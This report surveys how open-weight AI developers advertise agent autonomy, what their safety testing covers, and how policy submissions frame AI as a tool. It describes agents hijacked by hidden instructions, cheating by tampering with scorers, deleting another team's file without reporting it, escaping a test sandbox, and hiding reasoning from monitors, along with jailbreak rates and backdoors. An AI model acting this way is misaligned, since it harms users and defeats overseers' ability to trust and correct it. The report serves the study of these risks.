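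A model may also stop too early. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, gave Qwen3.5-27B up to 12 hours to improve a method for combining 3D scans taken from different angles. The model scored highly on a quality measure it had created, rated the result excellent and stopped after 12.1 minutes. But the measure compared the result with only one of the views, so the method could miss surfaces visible from the others.

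This is a single case, and the researchers, several of whom were at Alibaba, had a reason to choose it because they were presenting their own retrained version of the model. That version kept experimenting and ended with a score 27% higher. They had trained it on 2,852 recorded attempts at long tasks by a DeepSeek model, which also raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6% to 55.8%. It seems a developer can teach persistence with fairly few examples, so one Qwen model may give up after minutes while another continues for hours. The original model's mistake also shows a risk of self-checking, which lets a model decide for itself when it has finished.

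### What other outside testers found

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading US models, while DeepSeek estimated three to six months. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two that DeepSeek could not have trained on, one of them a software engineering test that CAISI built itself. Those two benchmarks may explain some of the difference between the estimates, but the estimates also cover different mixes of skills.

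GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, shows a similar gap. The company placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model at its release, but found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis's tests on long office tasks, The Decoder reports. Its rating was 732 points above K2.6's, which on the usual scale would mean winning about 98 or 99 of every 100 comparisons between the two. The tasks are private, so Moonshot is unlikely to have trained on them. In a separate test of factual knowledge, K3 got more answers right than K2.6, but its hallucination rate was also higher, at 51% compared with 39%. If nobody is checking the model's work, a fact it invents partway through a long job could affect everything it does afterwards.

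### One good run and a success rate

In their launch posts, Moonshot and Alibaba mostly support their claims about long runs with single examples that they selected themselves. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails nine times out of ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and the company can then publish an accurate description of a successful run.

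US and British government testers had K3 attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a network of about 20 computers. Tabbit's *In a scoped cyber assessment it beat GLM-5.2, but ACE was 0/41* (2026) reports that K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten runs and got through 17 steps on average. If a post had described only the successful run, readers would have learned that K3 broke into an entire network by itself, but not that it usually got about halfway. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate of less than 1% or more than 40%.

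*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that K3 was substantially more reliable on long cyber tasks than the open-weight models the company had tested before, and that it recovered from failed approaches. K3 made progress on a harder set of tasks but had no verified solutions.

Repeating long runs is expensive, which may be why companies rarely do it. But Moonshot must know how many times it tried the chip design before one attempt worked, and it could publish that number without paying for more runs.

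### Which of the claims hold up

The claim that these models act, in Moonshot's sense, is well supported. In nearly all the tests above, the model chose its own steps without a person approving them. "Without human intervention" therefore also describes ordinary benchmark runs, including those the model fails. Outside results also support Moonshot's claim that K3 is near the frontier on long office work.

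K2 Thinking can make 300 tool calls and V4 can handle a long context, but a model can use all of that capacity and still get the job wrong. For a buyer, METR's figure for K2 Thinking, 15 minutes at 80% reliability, is more useful than the number of tool calls, even though it comes from METR's older method and depends on its choice of harness.

No outside group appears to have repeated Alibaba's 16-day software project, Moonshot's 48-hour chip design or the five days in which K2.6 managed Moonshot's systems. Anyone with enough hardware could try something similar with the open weights, but they could not reproduce the original runs because they don't have the full prompts, the harness settings or, in Alibaba's case, the feedback from users.

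The claims about initiative are the least tested. Every benchmark here starts by giving the model a task, so a high score is no evidence that K2.6 is good at "proactive" work or that DeepSeek's Super-Agent picks the right bugs out of a group chat. A test of initiative would have to count the useful jobs the system found, the ones it missed, and the jobs it took on but should have left alone.

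## What do the same documents say about the risks and limits of autonomy?

Developers of open-weight models write far more in their release documents about harmful answers than about what an agent might do unsupervised. Moonshot covers the subject in a couple of items on a list of 47 in its Kimi K2 technical report, and in one paragraph of its K3 launch post. OpenAI reports much more testing of gpt-oss, but mainly of what criminals could do with it.

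An agent can do harm because its user asks for something harmful, such as help breaking into a network. It can also do harm when the user's request is innocent. Someone else may have hidden an instruction in a web page or email that the agent reads and obeys, which security researchers call agent hijacking. Or the agent may choose a bad step, like deleting a colleague's file to free disk space. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses all of them can still make this kind of mistake.

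### Kimi K2's safety tests

Moonshot AI tested K2 with Promptfoo, a program that generates hostile prompts, and ran the same tests on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The tests used 47 kinds of prompt in five categories. The team tried each kind as a plain request and with four methods of getting round a model's refusals. Each combination had three prompts, or six if it worked in both English and Chinese. People reviewed the results, and one reviewer judged each test set to keep the standard consistent.

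| Category | Kinds of prompt | K2's pass rate on plain requests | K2's lowest pass rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 9 | 98.0% | 64.7% |
| Crime | 11 | 100% | 56.1% |
| Misinformation | 11 | 97.3% | 64.0% |
| Privacy | 5 | 100% | 76.7% |
| Security | 11 | 77.8% | 43.9% |

K2 had or tied for the best score in 9 of the 25 comparisons with the other models, and Qwen3 did so in 12. Some of the passes may be weak evidence of safety, because Moonshot found that hostile prompts could lose their original meaning after several rounds of rewriting, leaving the model nothing harmful to refuse.

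The item closest to autonomy is "Excessive Agency", which usually means that an AI system has, or uses, more power to act than its job requires. Moonshot lists it under misinformation, next to hallucination, political opinions and religious sensitivity. Another item there, "Unsupervised Contracts", seems to be about a model making commitments on somebody's behalf. Moonshot doesn't define excessive agency or score it separately, and can have tested K2 on it with at most 30 prompts.

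At the end of the safety section, Moonshot says that some of Promptfoo's tests involve misusing outside tools. It calls these tests "more suitable for evaluating agent models with tool-calling capabilities" and says they may have limited relevance to "base LLMs". This is odd because the report is titled "Open Agentic Intelligence" and Moonshot had trained the model on tens of thousands of examples of tool use. The weights alone are not an agent, but Moonshot had run K2 in a harness to measure how well it repairs code, and it could have used the same harness to test whether K2 does anything it shouldn't.

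Moonshot's list of K2's limitations is about performance. Moonshot says K2 may do worse on some tasks if a developer enables tools unnecessarily, which at least gives developers a reason not to enable every tool they have.

### Moonshot's warning about K3

Moonshot AI was more direct a year later, in its launch post for K3. It writes under the heading "Excessive proactiveness" that K3 "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it encounters a minor problem or an ambiguous request during a task. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long and difficult tasks.

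Moonshot doesn't explain the connection, but the training reward is a likely link. During training, an agent may earn nothing for stopping to ask a question but can earn the full reward by guessing and finishing the task. Suppose a programmer asks K3 to fix a login test that fails because the database contains an outdated account. K3 could change the test, change the account or ask which the programmer wants. If real customers use that database, a wrong guess could harm them.

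In the same post, Moonshot advertises K3 as able to sustain long engineering sessions "with minimal human oversight". This ability and the limitation probably come from the same training. Longer runs give the model more opportunities to guess, and with minimal oversight, people are less likely to correct a guess before the model builds on it. Moonshot doesn't say how often K3 makes unexpected decisions, but if it made one in every 500 actions, a job like its chip-industry website, with about 3,900 searches and data pulls, would contain about eight.

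Moonshot advises developers who need an agent to stay within clear boundaries to put "more explicit behavioral constraints" in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read. This should help with problems the programmer can foresee. However, an instruction such as "never change the database" works only if K3 interprets it correctly and follows it. Withholding the database password would be safer, but Moonshot's advice doesn't cover permissions or approvals.

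The post also warns that K3's output "may become highly unstable" if the harness fails to return all of the model's earlier reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 partway through a session with another model. Moonshot describes this as a quality problem and recommends a harness with verified compatibility, such as its own Kimi Code. But an agent's output includes its tool calls, so an unsuitable harness could also make the agent's actions erratic.

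There are no safety test results in the post. Moonshot left further details of its evaluations to K3's technical report.

### OpenAI's misuse tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI assumed that attackers would retrain gpt-oss, so it retrained the model itself before the release. It made two versions of gpt-oss-120b, one for biology and one for hacking, based on what a skilled and well-funded attacker might do. It rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, then trained each version further in its subject. OpenAI tested both against the "High" thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither reached them.

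OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to the biological abilities of open models in general, and concluded that it would not, partly because Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 reasoning model had come out during its testing and had similar scores. This argument is about the difference one release makes, so every developer could use it in turn while the abilities of open models as a whole kept rising.

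METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It did not adopt a recommendation to use a better harness in all the tests, which would let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from doing so in the rest. It may have underestimated the gain, since Ma and colleagues later raised a model's pass rate considerably by changing only the harness, though they tested office and computer tasks, not attacks. OpenAI describes its hacking results as probable lower bounds because better scaffolding could improve them.

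Some of these tests do involve autonomy. In a "cyber range", the model gets a goal and must plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses such ranges to assess how well a model can sustain a long attack by itself. OpenAI tested models on five scenarios, and no model solved any of them, even with hints. K3 has since completed a different simulated attack, so the gpt-oss result is weak evidence of what open models can do now.

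The third category in OpenAI's framework is AI self-improvement, meaning work that could speed up AI development. OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss could fix real bugs, reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff and replicate published AI research. OpenAI's closed models o3 and o4-mini did best overall, although gpt-oss came within two percentage points of o4-mini on the staff's code changes. OpenAI did not train a special version for this category because it thought gpt-oss could plausibly reach "High" only in the other two. These tests again measure whether gpt-oss can do AI research when asked, not what it does unprompted.

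### Written reasoning that others can monitor

The part of the gpt-oss card most relevant to unattended work is about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or calls a tool. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on this reasoning because its earlier research had found that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them and still misbehave.

Someone running the model can have a second program read the reasoning and stop the agent if, for example, it plans to delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. This is useful when no person is reading, such as at night. OpenAI doesn't supply such a monitor with the model but hopes developers will build them. Anyone who retrains the weights could also influence the reasoning in ways that make it less reliable, perhaps without meaning to. OpenAI warns developers not to show the raw reasoning to users,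 because it can contain invented or unsafe material.

The card reports weaker results on hijacking. OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss keeps to its ranking of messages by having user messages try to make the model reveal a password or output a phrase such as "access granted". The models did poorly, and OpenAI concludes that a developer may be less able to prevent misuse of gpt-oss by writing rules in the system message.

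This is a problem for anyone who follows advice like Moonshot's with gpt-oss. The tests also leave out the most likely way to attack an agent, which is through a web page or file it opens during a task. Tool results rank last in OpenAI's order of authority, so the model should ignore instructions in them, but these tests don't measure whether it does.

OpenAI tells businesses that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protection built into the models it hosts. It says they can also retrain gpt-oss to resist attacks they encounter. This is an advantage of open weights, but the same freedom also lets an attacker remove the model's refusals.

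### Alibaba, DeepSeek and two fuller reports

Qwen's model card for Qwen3-Coder explains how to connect the model to tools, but it has no safety section and no guidance on which tools to withhold. This omission is weak evidence about what Alibaba tested, because a company can report safety work elsewhere or keep it private, and the general Qwen3 model did well in Moonshot's comparison.

DeepSeek is candid about what its agents can't do. Its V4 technical report says that V4-Pro matches K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on coding tasks for agents, but that all three open models still trail closed ones. The earlier V3.2 report says that model can check its work until it runs out of context. Customers can learn from these passages when a DeepSeek agent is likely to fail, but not how much damage it might do in the process.

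Other developers have started to treat safety in conversation and safety in agentic tasks separately. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's K2, tests the models both as chatbots and as agents. It finds that training a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation "transfers only partially to tool-grounded action". The models recognise dangerous words better than dangerous situations, so they miss a harmful task if it is worded innocuously or split into small steps.

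K2-Horizon's developers conclude that their results do not support unattended use at any model size, particularly if the agent reads untrusted content. They recommend having a person approve consequential actions and limiting which files and programs the agent can use. This is an unusually plain statement for a developer to make about its own product. It also bears on the models in the main comparison, because K2-Horizon was level with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and seven points behind Kimi K3 on a measure of whether malicious tasks make usable progress. If K2-Horizon's score is too low for unattended use, V4-Flash's presumably is too.

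The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has sections on loss of control, agentic safety and prompt injection (the technique behind hijacking). It also includes an outside test of cheating. It is therefore practical to include safety testing of agents with a release.

### Outside tests of hijacking

Hijacking works because tool results, including the text of any email the agent opens, go into the same prompt as the user's request. The model then has to distinguish instructions from information.

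In September 2025, CAISI published results for DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The announcement gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. It also has a political purpose, and quotes the US Commerce Secretary saying that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. However, CAISI later reported a much better result for another Chinese model, which is some reason not to discount the finding as politically motivated.

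CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports tests of agents in a simulated office, with attacks inserted into their email, calendar and documents. CAISI used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks against each model, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. CAISI's security and safeguard tests also covered DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Z.ai had published no agent-security results of its own.

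GLM-5.2's results were less reassuring when the user was the attacker. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it never refused during ten CAISI tasks that involved developing working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which ran for up to 300 turns. This fits the K2-Horizon finding that refusal training carries over poorly from conversation to actions.

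*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar finding from British and US testers. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. In the run where K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack, the testers had told it to attack and given it initial access. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The test therefore shows that K3 can sometimes carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network without help, but it provides no evidence that K3 would start one during an innocent task.

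CAISI has published less about how Kimi and DeepSeek agents behave when the user means no harm. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covers capability, censorship and adoption, and its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers capability and cost. Neither includes hijacking results.

### Outside tests of cheating

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, comes closer to testing what agents do on innocent tasks. One of its benchmarks, which Gray Swan files under "loss of control", measures how often agents cheat at ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an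 agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), open models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in a test of how often AI models cheat. Two closed models did even worse, with Grok 4.7 cheating in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also closed, cheated in 0.8%. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't prevent cheating. How a company trains its model probably matters more.

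Moonshot's poor result is consistent with its warning about K3, but they are different problems, because an agent that wrongly guesses what its user wants has not cheated. Gray Swan's shared storage example is closer to what Moonshot describes, because the agent did its job but also made a decision that belonged to someone else.

Gray Swan also holds public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In November 2026, the easiest model to break was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from NVIDIA's open family, whose safeguards failed in 11.4% of attempts. The hardest was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%. An attacker can keep trying against an agent that works all night. If each attempt were independent, 20 attempts would have about a 91% chance of breaking the Nemotron model at least once and about a 6% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra.

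### Do the safeguards belong in the harness?

A developer could reply that a model's documents are the wrong place to look for most of this. The harness carries out every action, so permissions, approvals and sandboxes belong there. There is good evidence for this view, since OpenAI's models were far less prone to breaking into other systems under a production harness and system prompt than in a research set-up. Most of the precautions that the K2-Horizon developers recommend would also be implemented in the harness. Putting controls there is sound advice for a company that runs an agent on its own computers, since the agent can't delete payroll records it can't access.

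However, a permission can allow unwanted actions along with necessary ones. The agent in Gray Swan's example needed permission to delete files because deleting files was its job. A harness could have required a person to approve each deletion, but then the agent would not have been working unattended. Users of models advertised as more autonomous therefore have to rely more on the model's own choices within its permissions.

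The hijacking tests also show that some of the protection against hijacking is in the weights. CAISI ran its agents in the same simple harness and added no safeguards to the open models, and GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than the other open models. The comparison with closed US models is less controlled because those models had their developers' extra safeguards. Only the developer has full control over the protection in the weights before release, and a buyer can't judge it from a list of harness settings.

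Even a carefully designed harness can fail. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. Most people who download an open model have fewer resources than OpenAI to build a sandbox.

Nobody has to run an open-weight model in a careful harness. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot released K3's weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own infrastructure. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once people have downloaded the weights. A hurried programmer can switch off approvals because they are annoying. A model that resists hijacking and asks before it guesses still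 gives that user some protection.

An attacker can remove both the harness's limits and the model's refusals, leaving only the limits of the model's abilities as protection. OpenAI's tests of deliberately retrained models are therefore the most relevant to this case. But their results reflect the harnesses and training methods of August 2025, and others can keep improving both.

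## Who calls AI a tool in policy submissions, and what does the word do there?

Some advocates of openness call AI a tool when they write to governments, but their requests rarely depend on the word. Meta did so most plainly in 2024, in an answer about copyright. Other advocates argue mainly that open models help American companies compete, support research or add little risk. When a US agency asked about AI agents in 2026, respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats.

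### Three requests for comment

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on internet policy, opened the first round of comments in early 2024. An executive order from President Biden had told the agency to study powerful, adaptable models whose weights are widely available. The agency received 362 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

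When NTIA announced the request, its head, Alan Davidson, also used the word "tool", saying open models could spread innovation "by making powerful tools accessible". He warned that the same accessibility "also poses serious risks". So an official weighing restrictions could use the word as easily as a company that opposed them. In its later report, NTIA credited open models with "a wide spectrum of benefits" and advised the government to monitor them but not restrict them for now.

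In February 2025, the White House asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". It received 10,068 responses, according to NITRD, the federal research programme that published them. The plan's goal gave those seeking help with open models a reason to write about American competitiveness. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) describes support for open-source AI from both companies and academic bodies.

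The third round was about agents and began with NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January. NIST is the US standards institute, and CAISI, the centre that tested DeepSeek's agents for hijacking, is part of it. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts over 80 substantive comments, filed in March.

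Each request asked about something different. If respondents used different words in 2026 than in 2024, the difference may be due more to the questions than to a change of mind.

### Meta and the printing press

In its comment to NTIA, Meta (2024) calls generative AI "a tool, no different from the printing press, the camera, or the computer" and says people are ultimately responsible for how they use a tool. Meta argues that the person using a model writes the prompts that "determine the content of the output", just as a photographer chooses the settings and the subject.

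Meta is answering a question about intellectual property in this passage. If a model is like a camera, the user makes the picture, and the company that supplied the model is like the camera's manufacturer. Meta wants copyright law to treat generative AI like sound mixing and photo editing, which it calls "neutral commercial technologies". The comparison helps protect Meta from claims over what its users produce. Meta doesn't repeat the camera comparison in its answers about security, where it bases its argument on what attackers can already do without open models.

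Elsewhere in the comment, Meta uses the same word for Audiobox, an audio model it decided not to release. It gave only a small group of researchers access because "tools like Audiobox" could help people impersonate someone's voice. Meta evidently accepts that a developer has some responsibility for the consequences of releasing a tool, since it would otherwise have had little reason to withhold this one.

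Meta mentions agents once, when explaining why nobody can predict how quickly open models will match closed ones. It notes that "a highly complex agent" is very different from a program that summarises text. The single mention is unsurprising, since Meta's main open model at the time was Llama 2 and Moonshot's K2 was more than a year away.

### Who else uses the word

OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that there were "many paths to safe and beneficial AI". OpenAI (2025) was more specific in its submission on the Action Plan, listing among its principles the freedom for developers and users to "direct our tools as they see fit". In exchange, they would follow technical standards and face consequences if they did not. The word "direct" gives the user control, much as Meta's camera example does, but OpenAI attaches a condition that Meta's passage lacks.

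In the submission, OpenAI also asks for protection from state laws on the security of frontier models, such as California's SB 1047, a bill that would have put duties on developers. Its stated reason is that hundreds of different state bills would slow American companies down while Chinese ones caught up. It doesn't base the request on its models being tools.

OpenAI seems to have carried some of this language from its policy work into a product announcement. In March 2025, it told the White House that many countries would prefer to build AI "on democratic rails". Five months later, it wrote of "democratic AI rails" in its gpt-oss launch post.

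Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, makes the argument without using the word "tool". Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) summarise the firm's submission in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, pointing out that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law prohibits using one to hurt somebody. They want the government to treat AI the same way, by punishing those who break existing laws and filling any gaps in those laws.

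One of them had already compared AI to a hammer on the firm's blog. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) writes that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but lawmakers don't set up a separate regime for making hammers. This is the clearest example of the tool framing, although Perault was writing for the public and for state legislators generally, not answering a consultation.

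That example depends heavily on the choice of a hammer. People also use cars, medicines and aircraft for their own purposes, and governments regulate how companies make all three. Calling a product a tool therefore doesn't settle whether its manufacture needs rules. That depends on how much damage a faulty one can do and whether the user can tell it is faulty.

Hugging Face (2025) uses "tool" only in passing. It reports that 51% of surveyed companies using "open-source AI tools" saw a positive return, compared with 41% of those that did not use open source. It also advises agencies to choose "the most efficient tool" that does a job well enough. Neither sentence is about who is responsible for harm.

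| Submission | Does it call AI a tool? | What the passage supports | Agents or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2024 | Yes, like a printing press or camera | Making the user responsible for output under copyright law | One passing mention |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Yes, "our tools" | Freedom for users and developers who follow technical standards | None, though it discusses AGI |
| a16z, March 2025, as Ramaswamy and colleagues summarise it | No, but it compares AI to a computer | Rules on harmful use instead of model development | None |
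| Hugging Face, March 2025 | In passing | Wider and more efficient use of AI | None |

The Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of new technology, comes closer to Meta. In its comment to NTIA, it uses the word "tool" to support a request about open weights. It argues that "the open or closed nature of the tool" is not the main source of risk, and asks for enforcement against specific uses after harm has occurred (Abundance Institute, 2024).

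The Open Source Initiative's digest of the 2024 round gives a rough idea of how common the word is. It summarises 31 of the comments, most of them favourable to openness. Three summaries use "tool" for AI. GitHub refers to AI tools in research, the start-up investor Y Combinator to start-ups "harnessing these powerful tools", and the Alliance for Trust in AI to "AI models and tools". None of the three uses the word to argue that users are responsible for harm. Twelve of the 31 summaries mention competition or competitiveness, and none mentions agents.

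The summaries are incomplete; the one for Meta, for example, leaves out the printing press. The Open Source Initiative also chose comments it found compelling, and it had an interest in the outcome. A few dozen texts out of more than 10,000 is too small and selective a sample to estimate what share of respondents used the framing. Still, several of the best-known advocates in it made their case without the framing, which is a reason to doubt that "AI is a tool" is the standard argument for open weights.

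### The argument, premise by premise

The case that people associate with the word goes roughly like this:

1. A model does nothing until someone uses it.
2. The person who uses it is responsible for any harm.
3. Releasing the weights adds little risk beyond what already exists.
4. Rules should therefore apply to uses and to deployers (the organisations that put a model into service), and not to the release of weights.

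None of the submissions in the table sets out the full argument. Meta comes closest, but it supports the steps in answers to separate questions.

The opening premise is trivially true of the weights, since a file does nothing until a program loads it. It would also be true of a file containing a dangerous autonomous system, so one can accept it without thinking of AI as a tool. Meta's claim that the user's prompts determine the output is much stronger, because it makes whatever the model produces, in effect, the user's doing. That claim depends on the tool framing. It is more plausible for a picture of a sunset, where the user sees the result and decides what to do with it, than for a long series of actions.

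"Responsible" in the next premise also has a weaker meaning, that the user is responsible, and a stronger one, that only the user is. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that using AI "is not a defense" for someone accused of breaking the law. Hardly anyone would disagree, and the point holds whether AI is a tool, an agent or an accomplice. But it supports only the weaker meaning, because others can be responsible too. If a speeding car's brakes fail, the driver may be liable for speeding and the manufacturer for the brakes.

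To argue from there for rules that leave developers alone, an advocate needs the stronger claim that only the user is responsible. Calling AI a tool makes this claim sound natural, since people rarely blame the maker of a hammer. Perault's examples also help, because a criminal who uses AI to commit fraud, violate someone's civil rights or share intimate images without consent is an obvious culprit. He does not discuss a user who meant no harm.

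The submissions mostly don't make the stronger claim. Meta distinguished the model's provider, the developers who adapt it, the deployers and the end users, and asked for a "clear differentiation of responsibilities" among them. In the same round, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, called risk management a shared responsibility.

The third premise is about marginal risk, which compares two situations:

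marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the weights − risk if it does not

Suppose criminals would break into 1,000 companies a year through phishing emails without an open model, and 1,020 with it. The model's marginal risk is the 20 extra break-ins a year, even if the criminals now use it to write every email. Meta gives phishing as an example of a risk that language models do not necessarily increase, because attackers could already write such emails and the harm comes only when someone opens one and acts on it.

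The baseline includes closed models and the open models already available. Anyone can pay to use a closed model, and its weights may leak. Hugging Face (2024) adds that a hosted service can spread a model's abilities very widely without releasing anything, and that an open model of similar quality had followed every recent prominent closed model. The Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) likewise finds no evidence of specific risks beyond those closed models already pose.

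This premise does not depend on calling AI a tool. One can compare open and closed agents the same way, by asking how much more often people would misuse the open one or how much more easily attackers could hijack it. The answer could go either way. Meta concedes the same drawbacks of open weights that OpenAI later listed in its gpt-oss model card, such as the inability to revoke access.

Comparisons of this kind also go out of date. Meta's evidence dates from when it could present Llama 2 as a rival to GPT-3, so it is of little use for judging a model such as Kimi K3, which has completed a simulated attack on a whole network. A new comparison would have to use the closed models and attack programs of 2026. Small marginal risks can also add up over many releases, which is a problem for OpenAI's argument about biology and gpt-oss too.

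The third premise doesn't fully support the conclusion. If open models are hardly riskier than closed ones, the government has a good reason to treat the two alike, but it could do so by regulating the development of both. One of Meta's recommendations says that the focus should be "the responsible development of all AI models", although the company asks elsewhere for policy with "a focus on end-use". The two requests are consistent if Meta means voluntary standards for development and legal duties for use, which seems to be its position.

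The conclusion can also be defended without the premises. Databricks, a data and AI company, told NTIA that rules for highly capable models should focus on consumer-facing and high-risk deployments, with the duties on the deployer. Someone could agree because they think of the model as an agent, since the deployer usually decides what the model can delete and when it has to ask permission. Ramaswamy and colleagues give a different reason, that a start-up with no lawyer on staff can't cope with complicated rules on model development. That would be true even if models were nothing like tools, but this burden has to be weighed against whatever harm the rules would prevent.

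### Arguments for openness on other grounds

Economic arguments dominate the 2025 submissions. Stanford HAI (2025) lists open innovation first among its recommendations and calls it a "strategic advantage" for the United States. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM co-founded, begins by claiming that open-source AI is good for the American economy and asks the government to use more of it. In a later consultation on science policy, a16z (2025) asks for public computing resources and data so that newcomers can compete "on the merits of ideas rather than access to capital".

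Hugging Face gives the most figures. It cites an estimate that open technical systems return about 2,000 times what people invest in them, so $4 billion could produce $8 trillion. It also says the average country would lose 2.2% of its GDP without open-source software. However, at least the GDP figure is about ordinary software, which programmers can read and correct line by line. Nobody can do that with a file of weights, so the benefits of open models may be much larger or smaller.

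Hugging Face's practical arguments are more convincing. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep the same version for years, whereas the supplier of a hosted model may change it. An organisation with secret data can run an open model on offline machines. These benefits also apply to agents, perhaps more strongly, since an agent that reads a hospital's files handles more data than a chatbot that answers one question about them.

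Developers also defend open weights on research and security grounds. Meta reports that releasing OPT, an earlier language model, allowed University of Maryland researchers to advance watermarking, which marks text so that software can recognise it as machine-made. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains open models, told NTIA that open weights let people close to a deployment study what happens inside the model. This argument would be stronger if models turned out to be agents with habits of their own, because outsiders would have more to look for.

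The Center for Data Innovation (2024) compares open models to encryption, which also has both civilian and military uses, and argues that restricting them would slow innovation without reducing risk. Meta makes a similar comparison with American export controls on the encryption in early web browsers. The government later withdrew many of those controls. The comparison is strongest on the difficulty of enforcement, since people can copy both encryption programs and model weights across a border in minutes, but it is weaker on danger because encryption doesn't take actions.

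Some respondents treat software as speech. TechFreedom supports open-source AI, defends the First Amendment, and argues that the government should enforce existing laws. Meta also briefly mentions the First Amendment. This argument is rather hard to reconcile with comparing AI to the printing press. The US Constitution protects the press because of what people publish with it, and a court might see a file of weights as more like the machine than the newspaper.

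One comment does address control. The executive order behind NTIA's request defined the models of concern partly by their potential to evade human control. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) objects that this category is too open-ended and wants regulation to address actual harms instead of speculative ones. The objection had some merit at the time, when there was little evidence about how models behave without supervision. Tests of cheating and hijacking have since made parts of the category easier to measure.

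### The 2026 request about agents

By January 2026, the government was using the developers' vocabulary. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes CAISI describing agents as "capable of taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". CAISI asked how companies protect such systems from hijacking and backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in a model).

CAISI also asked about models that nobody has tampered with. Wallsten and Oh Lam explain that the request covers harm from misaligned behaviour and from specification gaming, where a model follows the letter of its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose. Such harm may involve no attacker or malicious user. CAISI was asking for technical methods rather than someone to blame, so an argument that starts by looking for the person who misused the tool is of little help here.

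The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Meta. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) discusses new methods for finding backdoors in open-weight models at scale. A backdoored model might write sound code until it processes a file containing a particular phrase, and then add a security flaw. The company that downloaded the weights wouldn't know about the backdoor, so holding it solely responsible would be strange.

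The same submission warns about unsafe configuration, where the deployer is at fault. Examples include running agents without proper access controls or extending them beyond what their designers intended. The Frontier Model Forum therefore supports both those who want checks on models and those who want duties on the people who run them.

Anthropic begins its response by saying that the term "AI agent" has no "rigorous, settled definition" yet, which it considers healthy in some ways because developers are still trying out different designs. Its examples range from chat assistants that run code to several agents working in parallel. That range would be a problem for anyone drafting a law, since a rule written for a coding agent might also cover a chatbot that looks things up. Free-market groups also responded, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute with *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request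 for Information*.

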